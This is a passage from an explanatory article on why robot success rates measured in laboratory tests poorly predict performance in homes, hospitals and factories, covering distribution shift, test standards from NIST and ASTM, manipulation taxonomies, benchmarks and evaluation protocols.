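# Why tests of robots before deployment do not predict how they behave in new environments

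## What a robot test shows and what it leaves open

Before a robot goes to work in a kitchen, hospital ward or factory, testers have it attempt a task several times under conditions they have chosen, and record the percentage of successes. That percentage predicts how the robot will perform in another kitchen only if the kitchen resembles the test conditions in the ways that affect the robot's performance. The kitchen's owner may read the percentage in a research paper or sales document and take it as a forecast, but can't tell from the percentage alone whether the kitchen is similar enough.

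### Policies, trials and success rates

Testers usually want to judge the robot's policy, the program that turns sensor readings, and often a written instruction, into movements. *A Survey of Embodied Learning for Object-Centric Robotic Manipulation* (2024) gives the standard definition, in which the policy takes the robot's observation as input and determines the action. Engineers can write a policy by hand, using a mathematical model of how the robot and the things around it move to compute the motions. According to *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021), this works when the engineers know the model and can observe the state of the world. When they do not know the model, the robot has to learn from samples of behaviour. A training procedure then fits the policy, nowadays mostly a neural network, to simulated attempts or human demonstrations,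 and nobody writes the rules that link camera images to arm movements. One prominent kind of learned policy is the vision-language-action model, which starts from a model trained on images and text and outputs robot actions.

Many systems mix the two. *Teach and Grow* (2026) describes one such design and notes that traditional controllers are often the most reliable choice for a local effect that engineers understand well.

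*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on learned control of multi-fingered robot hands and contrasts them with the older theory of grasping. Given the contact points and an assumption about friction, the older theory could prove that a grip immobilises an object. A learned policy has no such proof, only a score over many attempts, and "the score stands in for the proof". Proofs about control also have limits, because they depend on mathematical models of environments that engineers probably do not know, as *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* points out. But a proof at least lists its assumptions, so someone at a new site can measure the friction and check whether the proof still applies. A score depends on whatever conditions were present in the test room, without listing them.

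A trial is one attempt at the task. The procedure in *When Does Legacy Data Start to Help?* (2026) is fairly typical. Before each trial, the researchers return the robot to a fixed starting position and place the object at a new spot within a marked-out workspace. The robot has 30 seconds for a grasping task and 60 for an insertion task. Partial completion counts as failure, so a robot that picks up the part but never inserts it fails the trial. Within each block of trials, the researchers hold lighting and calibration fixed. This is good practice because it keeps stray changes from affecting the comparison, but it also means that each block tests the robot under only one lighting condition.

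The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes the task as defined. *Cross-Embodiment Causal Transfer from Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) writes it as

$$SR_k = \frac{100}{N_k}\sum_{e=1}^{N_k} s_{k,e}$$

where $N_k$ is the number of trials of task $k$, and $s_{k,e}$ is 1 if trial $e$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. For a robot with several tasks the paper then averages the task rates, giving each task the same weight. This is a reasonable convention for comparing methods. It has nothing to do with how often a household would ask for each task.

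Robot tests often use few trials. *PhAIL* (2026) looked at 13 recent papers on real-robot tests and found that they usually used 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals.

### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

Engineers use the abbreviation TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) for the work of producing evidence about a system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been trying to define these terms for AI systems. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) defines evaluation broadly, as any documented way of determining how far a system meets a set of criteria. Testing is one of several methods of evaluation, in which the evaluator measures defined characteristics by a specified, repeatable procedure. Verification checks whether developers have built the system to its specification,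 and validation checks whether the system suits its intended use.

Suppose a specification says that an arm must lift a two-kilogram box from a table within ten seconds. An engineer can verify that in any laboratory with a table and a stopwatch. Validation means establishing whether the arm is useful in a particular setting, such as a ward where the boxes sit on a trolley that nurses keep moving. The draft states explicitly that this requires knowing the use case and the context. The maker of a general-purpose robot can therefore verify it before the sale, but cannot validate it until the customer's use and setting are known.

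The definitions of all four terms are not settled. In August 2026, NIST was still asking for comments on them in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

### Which part of the experiment changes

Repeating an experiment makes a single success rate more informative, and how much more depends on what changes in the repeat. *Towards Using Multiple Iterated, Reproduced, and Replicated Experiments with Robots (MIRRER)* (Norton and Flynn, 2024) provides terms for describing these changes. It first separates the robot's configuration from its context, which is everything else about the system's operation that can affect the result. The configuration covers the robot's hardware and software, including the component being tested. Context has four parts: the input data (such as 3D models of the objects), the target objects, the task, and the environment, which includes the lighting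 and the layout of the bin.

| Experiment | Laboratory | Context | Robot configuration | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Same | Same | Same | Scatter from trial to trial |
| Context-varying | Same | Changed on purpose | Same | Generalisation |
| Reproduced | Another | Same | Same | Reproducibility |
| Replicated | Another | Same | Different | One component against another |

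The running example is a robot that picks objects from a bin and places them in a kit. The component being tested is the grasp planner, the software that decides where the fingers should go. The first laboratory tests planner A on one set of objects and then on a second set. Because the second experiment changes the context, the difference between the two results is evidence about generalisation, which is how well performance holds when someone deliberately changes the conditions. A second laboratory reproduces the original experiment with the same objects and robot configuration, then changes the lighting. A third laboratory replicates the experiment by keeping the original context but installing a different planner, D. It also runs planner A to compare the two on its own equipment.

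Norton and Flynn call an experiment "iterated" when it varies the context, but also when one laboratory keeps the context and changes the component. They warn that other authors swap the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated", or treat them as synonyms, so a reader who finds either word in a robot's test report needs to check what changed.

Researchers now commonly test robots in varied contexts. *EgoVerse* (2026), for instance, ran 20 trials per task in layouts that matched the robot's training data and another 20 with unfamiliar objects and environments. Results can differ even when researchers try to reproduce an experiment exactly. Norton and Flynn cite a case in which performance varied by 20% between two laboratories.

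None of the rows in the table describes sending a robot to a customer. The place, the objects, the lighting and usually the physical unit all change at the same time, and normally nobody records the changes.

### Why testing worked for the robot behind a fence

For decades it hardly mattered that tests did not predict how robots would behave in new environments, because the customer's site was known in advance. Saidi's *The NIST Measurement Science for Robotics and Autonomous Systems (MSRAS) Program* describes traditional robotics as custom solutions that use fixtures and complex tooling, are slow to integrate, have little or no agility, and are separated from people for safety.

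Each of those features costs money, and several of them also make a test informative. A fixture holds every part in the same place and at the same angle, so the robot never has to handle a part at an angle the engineers did not try. The fence keeps out people, who cause most of the unplanned events. If the engineers test the finished cell on the factory floor, they test the robot that will do the work, on the parts it will handle. If it succeeds 9,990 times in 10,000 (an invented figure), they have good reason to expect about the same success rate next week. They built the environment to match the test and kept it that way, so they did not have to predict how the robot would cope with a new one.

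A newer goal is to use robots in places that nobody has arranged for them, such as homes, where objects are not fixed in place. *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer for policymakers, reports that robots still do best on discrete tasks for which their makers designed and trained them, and fail when they have to adapt. Industrial robots that handle boxes and car parts well fail badly with the soft, stretchy materials of textile manufacturing. NIST observes that a system that works well in one evaluation may also do worse in deployment because the people there interact with it differently.

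### Two averages over the same robot

The difficulty has a simple mathematical form. Let $x$ stand for one set of conditions, such as a dim room with an unfamiliar mug, and let $s(x)$ be the probability that the robot succeeds under those conditions. Let $p(x)$ be the share of test trials that take place under $x$, and $q(x)$ the share of the robot's attempts in actual use that will take place under $x$. Then

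$$S_{\text{test}} = \sum_x p(x)\,s(x), \qquad S_{\text{use}} = \sum_x q(x)\,s(x).$$

The test estimates the first quantity. The person deciding whether to use the robot needs the second. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$S_{\text{use}} - S_{\text{test}} = \sum_x \big(q(x) - p(x)\big)\,s(x).$$

Researchers call the difference between $p$ and $q$ distribution shift. The two averages can differ even if the robot stays the same, since $s(x)$ is the same function in both. They are certain to be equal if the two mixes are equal or if $s(x)$ is constant, meaning the robot does equally well everywhere. The fenced cell keeps the mixes equal by design. Makers of general-purpose robots are betting that $s(x)$ will be nearly constant.

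LIBERO is a widely used research benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) notes that LIBERO's original test conditions closely resemble its training conditions, while real deployment can differ from both. The newer benchmark therefore changes the test conditions in a controlled way but keeps the same task and success criterion. Some changes last for a whole attempt, such as a lamp that stays off. Others happen partway through, such as someone moving the cup while the robot is reaching for it. A policy could handle one kind of change but not the other.

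A hypothetical example shows how large the gap can get. Suppose that only light and objects affect how a tidying robot behaves, and that each can take two values.

| Conditions | True success rate | Share of laboratory trials | Share of attempts in the home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright light, known objects | 95% | 90% | 25% |
| Dim light, known objects | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Bright light, new objects | 60% | 5% | 25% |
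| Dim light, new objects | 30% | 0% | 25% |

In the laboratory, the robot succeeds 0.90 × 95% + 0.05 × 70% + 0.05 × 60% = 92% of the time. In the home, the four rates count equally, so the average is 63.75%. A buyer who read "92%" and expected 8 failures in 100 attempts gets about 36. The laboratory figure was correct, and the testers made no errors in reaching it.

If the testers had kept separate counts for each condition and knew the home's mix of conditions, they could have partly estimated the home success rate in advance by multiplying each measured rate by its share in the home and adding the results. The three tested conditions contribute (95 + 70 + 60)/4 = 56.25 percentage points. The testers have no data for the remaining quarter of the robot's attempts, where the success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the home figure lies somewhere between about 56% and 81%. This range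 is 25 percentage points wide because a quarter of the home's attempts fall under untested conditions, so a thousand more trials in bright light with known objects would not narrow it.

Estimating the robot's success rate in dim light with new objects, which was not tested, requires an assumption about how the two losses combine. Dim light lowers the rate by 25 points and new objects lower it by 35, so if the losses add, the untested rate is 95 − 25 − 35 = 35%, and the home figure is 65%. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) gives some support for adding. It changed the camera viewpoint and table height together and found that the combined loss was roughly the sum of the separate ones. But this is only one study, and it is weak evidence about light and unfamiliar objects, whose difficulties could compound (an unknown mug is harder to recognise when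 its edges are in shadow). If the losses multiply instead, the untested rate is 44% and the home figure is 67%. The three tested rates fit both assumptions equally well, so only trials in dim light with new objects could distinguish between them.

Even the range of 56% to 81% is narrower than the testers can justify. If the laboratory ran 200 trials, the figures of 70% and 60% rest on only ten trials each, too few to make either reliable. The testers also took the home's mix of lighting and objects as given. If the family mostly uses the robot in the evening, so that three quarters of attempts happen in dim light and objects still divide evenly, the true figure falls to about 57%, and the range the testers can defend widens to 46% to 83%.

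### One robot, one task, one site

Reweighting also depends on the measured rates applying to the robot, task and place the buyer has in mind. Often the rates come from only one robot set-up, one test and one site. This is the one-off problem, in which evidence from a single set-up, test or site cannot show how results vary across others.

VerWey notes that there is no standard list of parts for building a robot and that each company pursues its own approach. A success rate therefore describes one particular assembly of arm, gripper, cameras and software, and it may not hold even for another robot of the same model. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) points out that robots of one model still differ in hardware, calibration and execution, so it tested its policies on two robots that had supplied none of the training data, with 60 trials per robot on each task. This checks whether a skill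 carries over to another robot of the same model, but not whether it carries over to a different model.

In Abuelsamen's survey, 98 of the 113 papers state a success criterion, and no two state the same one. One grasping paper requires the robot to hold the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another requires only half a second in simulation. A hand that drops everything after three seconds would fail the first test but pass the second. In one method for turning objects in the hand, researchers measure the result when the controller determines that it is done, so the policy influences its own score. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026) describes robot testing in general as fragmented and often ad hoc.

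Standard test methods help people compare robots. NIST describes them as agreed ways of measuring capabilities that isolate certain requirements and make testing repeatable. But isolating a requirement means leaving out many of the conditions a robot faces at work, so a standard test can rank two robots fairly and still poorly predict how either will perform on a hospital ward.

The site is the easiest of these to overlook, because a large number of trials hides it. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) treats a robot test as an attempt to estimate performance over a distribution of environments, and points out that always testing in one environment amounts to a degenerate distribution, with all of its weight on a single case. A thousand trials in one kitchen will estimate the success rate there to within a few percentage points, but they contain no information about how much the rate varies between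 kitchens.

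## Stating the claim and choosing the tests

No test can confirm or refute the statement "this robot loads dishwashers". It leaves open which robot, what counts as loaded, whose dishwasher and how often, so the maker can test one thing while the buyer imagines another. A testable version is longer. Here is a constructed example:

> Robot model R, with gripper G and software version 4.2, moves all the plates, bowls and mugs from a kitchen table into the lower rack of a dishwasher within ten minutes, without human help and without breaking anything. It succeeds in at least 90% of attempts, in homes with a table 70 to 80 cm high, a level floor and at least 150 lux of light.

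This gives a robot configuration, a task, a success criterion, a set of conditions and a required rate. A change in software version can matter as much as a new robot. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment by Robocurve in which an OpenAI model directed physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, the arms succeeded in 5 attempts out of 10. With the same AI model and modified control software, which let the model adjust speeds and send several commands at once, they succeeded in all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Hardware also changes, sometimes just by ageing. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that some of Agility Robotics' older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of position over time.

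The same robot can get a different score depending on how success is defined. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, had nine language models each control a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks. The best model scored 71.0 out of 100 under rules that give partial credit, but Laurente-Ticong reports that it completed 61 of its 100 attempts. The completion rate will matter more to a buyer who has to finish the job by hand after a partial success.

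The required rate is also ambiguous until someone says what it is a rate of. Let $x$ now stand for a home, with $s(x)$ and $q(x)$ as before, and let $D$ be the set of homes the claim covers. Then "90%" could mean either of these:

$$\sum_{x \in D} q(x)\,s(x) \ge 0.9 \qquad \text{or} \qquad s(x) \ge 0.9 \ \text{ for every } x \in D.$$

A robot that always succeeds in nine homes out of ten and always fails in the tenth has an average success rate of 90% if the homes use it equally often, but it is useless to one family in ten. The average may be enough for a maker budgeting for returns. A family deciding whether to buy one robot needs something closer to a claim about success in each home, which is much harder to support.

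### The conditions the claim covers

The table height, floor and lighting in the example form its operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. The term comes from automated driving, where a maker might restrict a car to motorways in dry weather. A claim about a narrow domain needs less evidence, and the fenced factory cell is an extreme example of such a domain. Roy, Posner and colleagues (2021), in *From Machine Learning to Robotics*, credit many of robotics' successes to engineers' ability to constrain the environment and the tasks. The drawback is that many kitchens fall outside the domain in the example.

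A domain limits which conditions can occur but not how often each one does, so a robot can have quite different success rates in two homes that both fit the example.

The limits are also useless unless someone at the new site can check them. Three documents from ASTM International, a standards organisation, supply much of the vocabulary for doing so. One of them, *Standard Practice for Documenting Environmental Conditions* (F3218, 2025), covers lighting, emissions from other sensors, temperature, humidity, electrical interference, air quality, the ground surface and boundaries such as walls. Some of these have grades that a person can apply with a tape measure. For example, a floor is flat if its height varies by no more than 6 mm over 3 m, and moderately flat if it varies by up to 12 mm. The tester also notes whether conditions stay the same, change between repetitions or differ between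 areas, and fills in a separate form for each distinct set of conditions.

ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Recording the A-UGV Test Configuration* (F3327, 2023) covers the robot itself. An A-UGV is a ground vehicle that drives without a person aboard. The record includes the make, serial number, hardware revision, software and firmware versions, speed limits and the distances at which safety sensors react. The tester must also save the vehicle's map and write down any constraint set by the person requesting the test, such as a preferred path or a speed below the maximum. If the speed constraint were missing, a reader could assume that a vehicle tested at half speed had succeeded at full speed.

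Testers who follow ASTM International's F3381, *Standard Practice for Describing Stationary Obstacles Utilized within A-UGV Test Methods* (2019), describe an obstacle's shape, dimensions, material and surface, and say whether it is a real object, such as a chair, or an artefact that another laboratory can build. They describe the obstacle as it is, even if it would appear different to a sensor. For example, a box with one matt black side can look smaller than it is to a laser scanner. The practice does not cover holes, moving obstacles, fixed walls or the obstacle's position in the test area.

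A tester who follows all three can say fairly exactly what the test conditions were. None of the three covers which conditions to choose, or how common they are at customers' sites. Two of them concern vehicles, so anyone testing a kitchen arm has to adapt them. Norton and Flynn suggest borrowing all three for research on robot manipulation, but they leave open how much detail makes a record "sufficiently complete". They worry that researchers will give up if recording becomes too laborious. Something similar happened at the start-up Kelo, which built a tool to link test runs of its disinfection robot to requirements, faults and software bugs. Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger found in *Testing Service Robots in the Field* that the developers used it only occasionally, because annotating each run and maintaining the tool took more time than the small team had.

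A test record with too little detail can omit the property that matters. Understanding Robots describes a Fauna Robotics robot that walked well on almost every surface but tripped on a very high-friction, textured carpet. The company responded by buying a lot of carpets. Recording the surface as "industrial carpet" would not distinguish that carpet from the ones the robot could cross. A friction measurement might, and F3218 refers to a standard for making one, but the tester would first have to suspect that friction matters.

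### Sorting the ways a task can change

A taxonomy of possible changes helps a tester notice what a plan has left out. Norton and Flynn's four parts of context sort changes by where they occur in the world. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, sort them by what the policy has to cope with. They start from a base task, change one thing, and ask three questions. Does the camera image at the start look different? Does the written instruction differ? Would an expert controlling the robot have to move differently? Any combination of yeses is possible, which gives seven categories once the case of no change drops out. With "put carrot on plate" as the base task, they look like this:

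| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Image | The sink is another colour |
| Instruction | "Put the orange object on the plate" |
| Required motion | The carrot is heavier but looks the same |
| Image and motion | The work surface is higher |
| Instruction and motion | "Put carrot in sink" |
| Image and instruction | The object has a new colour, and the instruction names it |
| All three | A courgette replaces the carrot |

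The taxonomy divides these categories into 22 axes, such as camera viewpoint and how an instruction is phrased. Gao and colleagues checked 15 earlier benchmarks, datasets and policy papers against 17 of the axes. Only two of the 15 varied properties of an object that a camera can't see, such as its weight or slipperiness. Gao and colleagues' own main benchmark doesn't vary them either. This is a serious gap for a robot that will handle wet glasses.

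The benchmark has 4 base tasks and 55 changed versions of them. Three vision-language-action models each attempted every task and version five times, for 885 trials in all. The models did poorly on most kinds of change. They did better when a change affected only the image than when it required new movements, except that moving the camera greatly reduced their performance. They also did poorly on most changes to the instruction, even though all three build on language models.

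Testers with a limited budget need to know whether a test on one axis can replace a test on another. Gao and colleagues found that the average correlation between models' scores was 0.84 among the image-only axes and 0.02 between axes from different categories. So a model's score under a new tablecloth may help predict how it handles a new plate colour, but is almost no help in predicting how it handles a higher table. Among the instruction-only axes the correlation was −0.07, so a test of rephrased instructions can't replace a test of "the orange object". These figures are rough because they come from a handful of models, but they support running at least one test in every category and several on language.

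Gao and colleagues first trained each model on 10 or 50 demonstrations per task in the test scene, so that they could control exactly what differed from training. A robot in a customer's kitchen, by contrast, would usually have no demonstrations from that room and would meet many of the changes at once.

### Why "tidy the kitchen" resists verification

Nobody can verify that a robot tidies the kitchen, because nobody can fully specify what "tidy the kitchen" means. Two people in the same house would disagree about whether the robot should throw out a half-eaten sandwich, or put away pills that someone left by the kettle as a reminder to take them. They might also change their minds after seeing what the robot did.

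Roy and colleagues use "verification" for a proof that the system is safe under all disturbances, and "validation" for testing that finds no failures or puts their probability below some threshold (a narrower meaning than NIST's). Both require a predefined specification of the behaviour and a model of the disturbances. For most realistic robots, they argue, engineers can hardly supply either outside a very narrow set of tasks and environments. Learning adds a further difficulty because most guarantees for learned systems are statistical. They apply to average behaviour rather than to the robot's next decision, and they usually assume that training and use have the same mix of conditions.

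That was in 2021, and researchers still describe the same obstacle. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, say that a goal such as "do not harm humans" is often too ambiguous to formalise, while pixels and neural activations carry no meaning that a rule could refer to. They propose working at a level in between, with structured descriptions of the objects in a scene and the relations between them, such as "cup on table", so that engineers could state rules about cups and tables. Applying these rules would still depend on the robot's vision, and a proof about cups does not help if the robot mistakes a cup for a bowl.

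Benchmark builders usually avoid this difficulty by replacing the instruction with conditions that can be checked. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction*, give the example of BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated household benchmark that defines activities by the states that objects must reach. "Tidy the kitchen" might become "every cup is in the cupboard and no food is on the worktop". A computer can check that, but a robot would pass even if it put dirty cups in the cupboard. Lai and colleagues recommend an "ambiguity check" to see whether users and maintainers understand the tasks and success conditions in the same way. This should catch unclear conditions, but it is less likely to catch missing ones, because people can agree on what the listed conditions mean without noticing that the list is incomplete.

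Such a list can easily omit damage. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis added a breakable dish and told the models that it was fragile, and seven of the nine models broke it at least once. Counting only the dishes in the rack would have missed the breakages.

A narrow job is much easier to specify. Kelo's disinfection robot, for example, cleans rooms with ultraviolet lamps and must turn them off near people. Published standards define overexposure, so the developers had a firm requirement from which to derive tests, such as whether the robot detects a person partly hidden by a desk or a wall. Even so, Ortega and colleagues report that informal sessions in which a developer tried to break the robot helped find corner cases that the risk assessment could have missed.

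Testers can similarly verify that a general kitchen robot does parts of its job, such as closing the dishwasher door or keeping clear of the hob. Deciding whether those parts add up to a tidy kitchen is validation, and the people who live in the home have to do it.

### Too many combinations to try

Even a perfectly specified task leaves too many conditions to test. Suppose a tester picks ten factors, such as lighting, table height and the wording of the instruction, and tries each at four levels. That makes $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations. At five minutes a trial, testing each combination once would take about ten years of working day and night, or 42 years of 40-hour weeks. The tester would then have only one success or failure per combination, which is very little evidence of how often the robot succeeds under those conditions.

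Ten factors is a modest number. Gao and colleagues' taxonomy has 22 axes, and two levels of each would already make 4,194,304 combinations.

Testers therefore skip nearly all combinations, and each way of choosing which to test assumes something about the robot. With ten factors at four levels each, changing one factor at a time from a standard setting takes only 31 conditions (the standard one and three alternatives for each factor), or under three hours at one trial each, but it assumes that changes don't interact. A pairwise design relaxes this assumption by testing every level of each factor with every level of every other factor at least once. There are 720 such pairs and one trial covers 45 of them, so the tester needs at least 16 trials and in practice a few dozen. This design will reveal any pair of levels that always makes the robot fail, but it can easily miss a pair that makes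 it fail half the time, or a problem that occurs only when three factors are at particular levels.

Kelo's engineers used equivalence partitioning, a standard method from software testing. They sorted possible cases into groups, expecting the robot to behave similarly within each group, and tested examples from each. This works as long as that expectation holds. It did not hold for Fauna's carpet, which a tester would naturally have grouped with other carpets even though the robot behaved differently on it.

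It would help to measure how much of the space a set of tests has covered. Software testers have tried counting how many of a neural network's neurons become active during testing, but Zheng and colleagues note that this count correlates weakly with finding defects. They prefer to measure coverage of things people can interpret, such as objects, spatial relations, movements and environmental conditions. The result still depends on who drew up the list, because a plan can cover every item and miss conditions that matter at a particular site. A tester who can run only a few hundred trials should therefore give priority to conditions that are common in the homes the claim covers, and to those in which a failure would hurt someone.

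### Apparatus, benchmarks and everyday scenes

Testers also have to choose the kind of test. The main options are good for different things.

| Kind of test | Best case for it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Standard apparatus for elementary abilities | Any laboratory can build a copy and compare robots on one ability | Whether a robot can combine its abilities to do a job |
| Fixed task benchmarks and competitions | Every robot attempts the same whole tasks, so progress is visible | Performance on tasks outside the set |
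| Varied everyday scenes | They expose robots to conditions that nobody thought to list | Whether two robots faced equally hard scenes |

The best-known standard apparatus comes from NIST's test methods for response robots, which search rubble or handle suspected bombs. A robot might have to cross a field of wooden blocks cut to set heights repeatedly while the tester counts completed crossings. ASTM publishes these methods as standards, and *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement* (Norton, 2025) lists the areas they cover as sensors, endurance, mapping, mobility and dexterity. The apparatus is simple enough for a second laboratory to copy, and a robot that can't cross the blocks probably shouldn't go into rubble.

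A standard test for one type of robot may not work for another. ISO 9283 measures how closely an industrial arm returns to the same position, but Norton reports that it does not give repeatable results for humanoids, and contrasts an arm running its commercial software with a Unitree G1 humanoid running a custom controller. A humanoid has to keep its balance while its hand moves, so more can vary between attempts.

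Competitions test these abilities together. The largest for humanoids was the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA set up to encourage work on robots for disaster response. NIST designed its tests. At the finals in June 2015, each of 23 teams had an hour to get its robot through eight tasks on a mock disaster course, including driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. Human operators helped remotely over a deliberately unreliable connection. Three teams completed all eight tasks, and KAIST of South Korea won with the fastest time, just under 45 minutes. Several robots fell over on the course. KAIST's robot could kneel and roll on wheels, so it avoided much of the risk of walking.

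It is hard to tell from a contest result whether a team found a good general solution or just a good way to win. Roy and colleagues argue that robotics contests often produce "point solutions", which meet the goal of the contest without solving the problem that motivated it. They acknowledge that contests have taught the field some general lessons, such as the value of suction cups for picking up objects. But teams prepare for the tasks they expect, and a team that has tuned its robot for a known door and valve has learned less about other doors than you might infer from its score.

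Fixed benchmarks have a similar weakness, and averaging scores across tasks adds another. RoboDojo is a simulated benchmark with 42 tasks, some needing precise movements and others needing general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra briefly topped the leaderboard, Understanding Robots compared results by task and found that the model did very well on the knowledge tasks but struggled with precision. The strongest specialised robot models did the reverse, so a couple more precision tasks might have put another model first.

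Replacing one knowledge task with a precision task can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A scores 80 on knowledge tasks and 20 on precision tasks, while model B scores 40 and 55. If 20 of the 42 tasks test knowledge and the rest test precision, A averages 48.6 and B averages 47.9. If 19 test knowledge, A averages 47.1 and B averages 48.2. A buyer who needs a robot to put test tubes into a rack should choose B in either case, and should look at the scores for individual tasks before the average.

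Fixed tasks also stop being informative as robots improve. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* points out that when every system scores above 90% on the same benchmark, the scores no longer separate them. (NVIDIA has an interest here, since the article introduces the company's own benchmarking platform.)

Tests in varied everyday scenes are closest to what a customer will see. DARPA's Fast Lightweight Autonomy programme, which Roy and colleagues describe, gave teams a standard flying vehicle, let them choose the sensors and tested the results in a range of environments. No choice of sensors worked well in all of them. Testing in only one building could have identified a best choice without revealing that it worked poorly elsewhere.

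However, such results are hard to compare or average, because two laboratories that each pick their own scenes will not pick equally hard ones. RoboArena addresses this problem by comparing policies across many laboratories. The way testers pick scenes also affects the failure rate. Kelo's exploratory sessions were useful because a developer was looking for failures, but for the same reason their failure rate is not a reliable forecast for an ordinary hospital corridor.

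### The proposed baseline for humanoids

In April 2026 NIST proposed a compact set of standard walking and handling tests in its *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*. The tasks, mostly derived from NIST's existing methods, are meant to represent the minimum that a buyer could expect of a commercial humanoid in a factory, home or hospital. Some combine moving about with handling objects, and some have the robot work in a confined space. The tasks require only minimal reasoning and understanding of the scene.

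NIST plans to build a limited number of the test rigs and give them free to US manufacturers and regional test facilities. Manufacturers who choose to take part can test their own robots or have NIST or another facility do it. The results will go to NIST under data-sharing agreements, and NIST will publish them in pooled form to show the state of the art.

That arrangement should encourage companies to join, since no one has to publish a bad score. But the pooled results will only show buyers how humanoids from the companies that volunteered perform as a group, not how the particular robot they are considering performed. NIST will also publish the designs so that developers can use the rig, or a virtual copy, for training. This makes sense if the aim is to improve the robots, but a robot that has practised on the rig will score better on it, and the score will then be weaker evidence of how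 the robot will handle stairs and shelves it has never seen. In their survey, Lai and colleagues recommend a "leakage check" for such overlap between training and testing.

In The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (29 May 2026), Aaron Prather of ASTM says that the industry still has no agreed way to measure what these robots can do and that marketing videos have filled the gap. NIST was then still looking for participants and asking which tasks to include, and no scores from the benchmark appear to have been published since. Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, has released its own benchmark for industrial humanoids and tried it on a Unitree G1. According to *Misst Fraunhofer humanoide Roboter?*, a German trade article, its six criteria include energy efficiency, functional safety and IT security. A companion tool rates the maturity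 of both the robot and the planned application, so the assessment at least considers the buyer's site.

### Do elementary scores predict work in the field?

Elementary tests are most informative when a robot fails them. If it can't lift two kilograms from a test stand, it won't lift a two-kilogram pan from a hob. Passing is much less informative, because a job needs several abilities in a row. Suppose that loading one dish takes five steps, and that the robot manages each step 95% of the time on a test rig. If failures at different steps are independent, it completes the whole sequence $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ of the time. If they aren't, the figure can be anywhere from 75%, when no two steps go wrong on the same attempt, to 95%, when they always go wrong together. All of these figures assume that the robot is as reliable in the kitchen as on the rig, which the rig tests don't establish.

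There seems to be little direct evidence on that point. Such evidence would require a study that scored several robots on standard apparatus, sent the same robots to work at many sites, and checked whether the scores predicted which did well. NIST's proposal doesn't cite such a study, and Norton's review of standards for humanoids doesn't report one. Norton leaves open whether benchmark results, which tend to be local to one laboratory, can support global comparisons through standard tests.

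The indirect evidence is discouraging. In the Artificial Analysis benchmark, all nine models earned full marks for steering the humanoid around packages in a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. Across 90 dishwasher trials, they placed five dishes in the rack. Because all the models had the same navigation score, it could not have predicted which would do better with the dishes. The benchmark was run in simulation and has no field results for comparison, so it shows only that one ability is a poor guide to another. Gao and colleagues' near-zero correlation between categories suggests the same for physical robots.

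People can make the same mistake with athletic feats. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, the best time for 100 metres fell from more than 20 seconds to 8.86 in a year, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told the publication that people, including him, are bad at judging which robot feats are impressive, and that picking up a Coke can may turn out to be very difficult.

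NIST's new rigs could provide the test scores for the missing study, since many humanoids would attempt the same tasks. The study would also need records of how those robots perform at work. Researchers would have to match these records to scores for individual robots, which only NIST and the manufacturers will see under the present plan.

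## Repeating a test in the same laboratory and in another

A tester who runs the same set of trials twice will rarely get the same score. Part of the difference is due to chance, and running more trials reduces it. The rest comes from unnoticed changes between the two runs, which more trials don't remove. A good protocol prevents some of these changes and helps the tester notice others.

### A protocol and the errors it prevents

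In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, mostly from the Toyota Research Institute, set out a protocol for comparing learned policies on physical robots. They illustrate the steps with robot arms that fold shirts, flip pancakes and push bowls.

The tester begins by writing down what counts as success. Three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. It poured out the ice, hesitated for a few seconds above the table, put the cup down and tipped it over. Two counted the trial as a failure and the third as a success. Evaluators who settle such cases as they arise can unintentionally favour the policy they hope will win. It is better to state before testing that the cup must end up standing on the table. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also want the designer of the behaviour to write the criterion and somebody else to apply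 it, because a second person is more likely to notice a gap in the wording.

Next, the tester fixes the starting conditions and restores them before every trial, so that no policy gets easier starts than another. One way to do this is to overlay a saved photograph of the scene on the live camera picture and move the objects until the two match. In the shirt-folding test, two policies each had five attempts from each of five starting arrangements. Policy A succeeded in 72% of its attempts and policy B in 80%. Both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements, so all the failures came from the other two, where A succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and B in 5. If the team had tested A only from the easy arrangements and B only from the hard ones, A would have scored 100% and B 50%.

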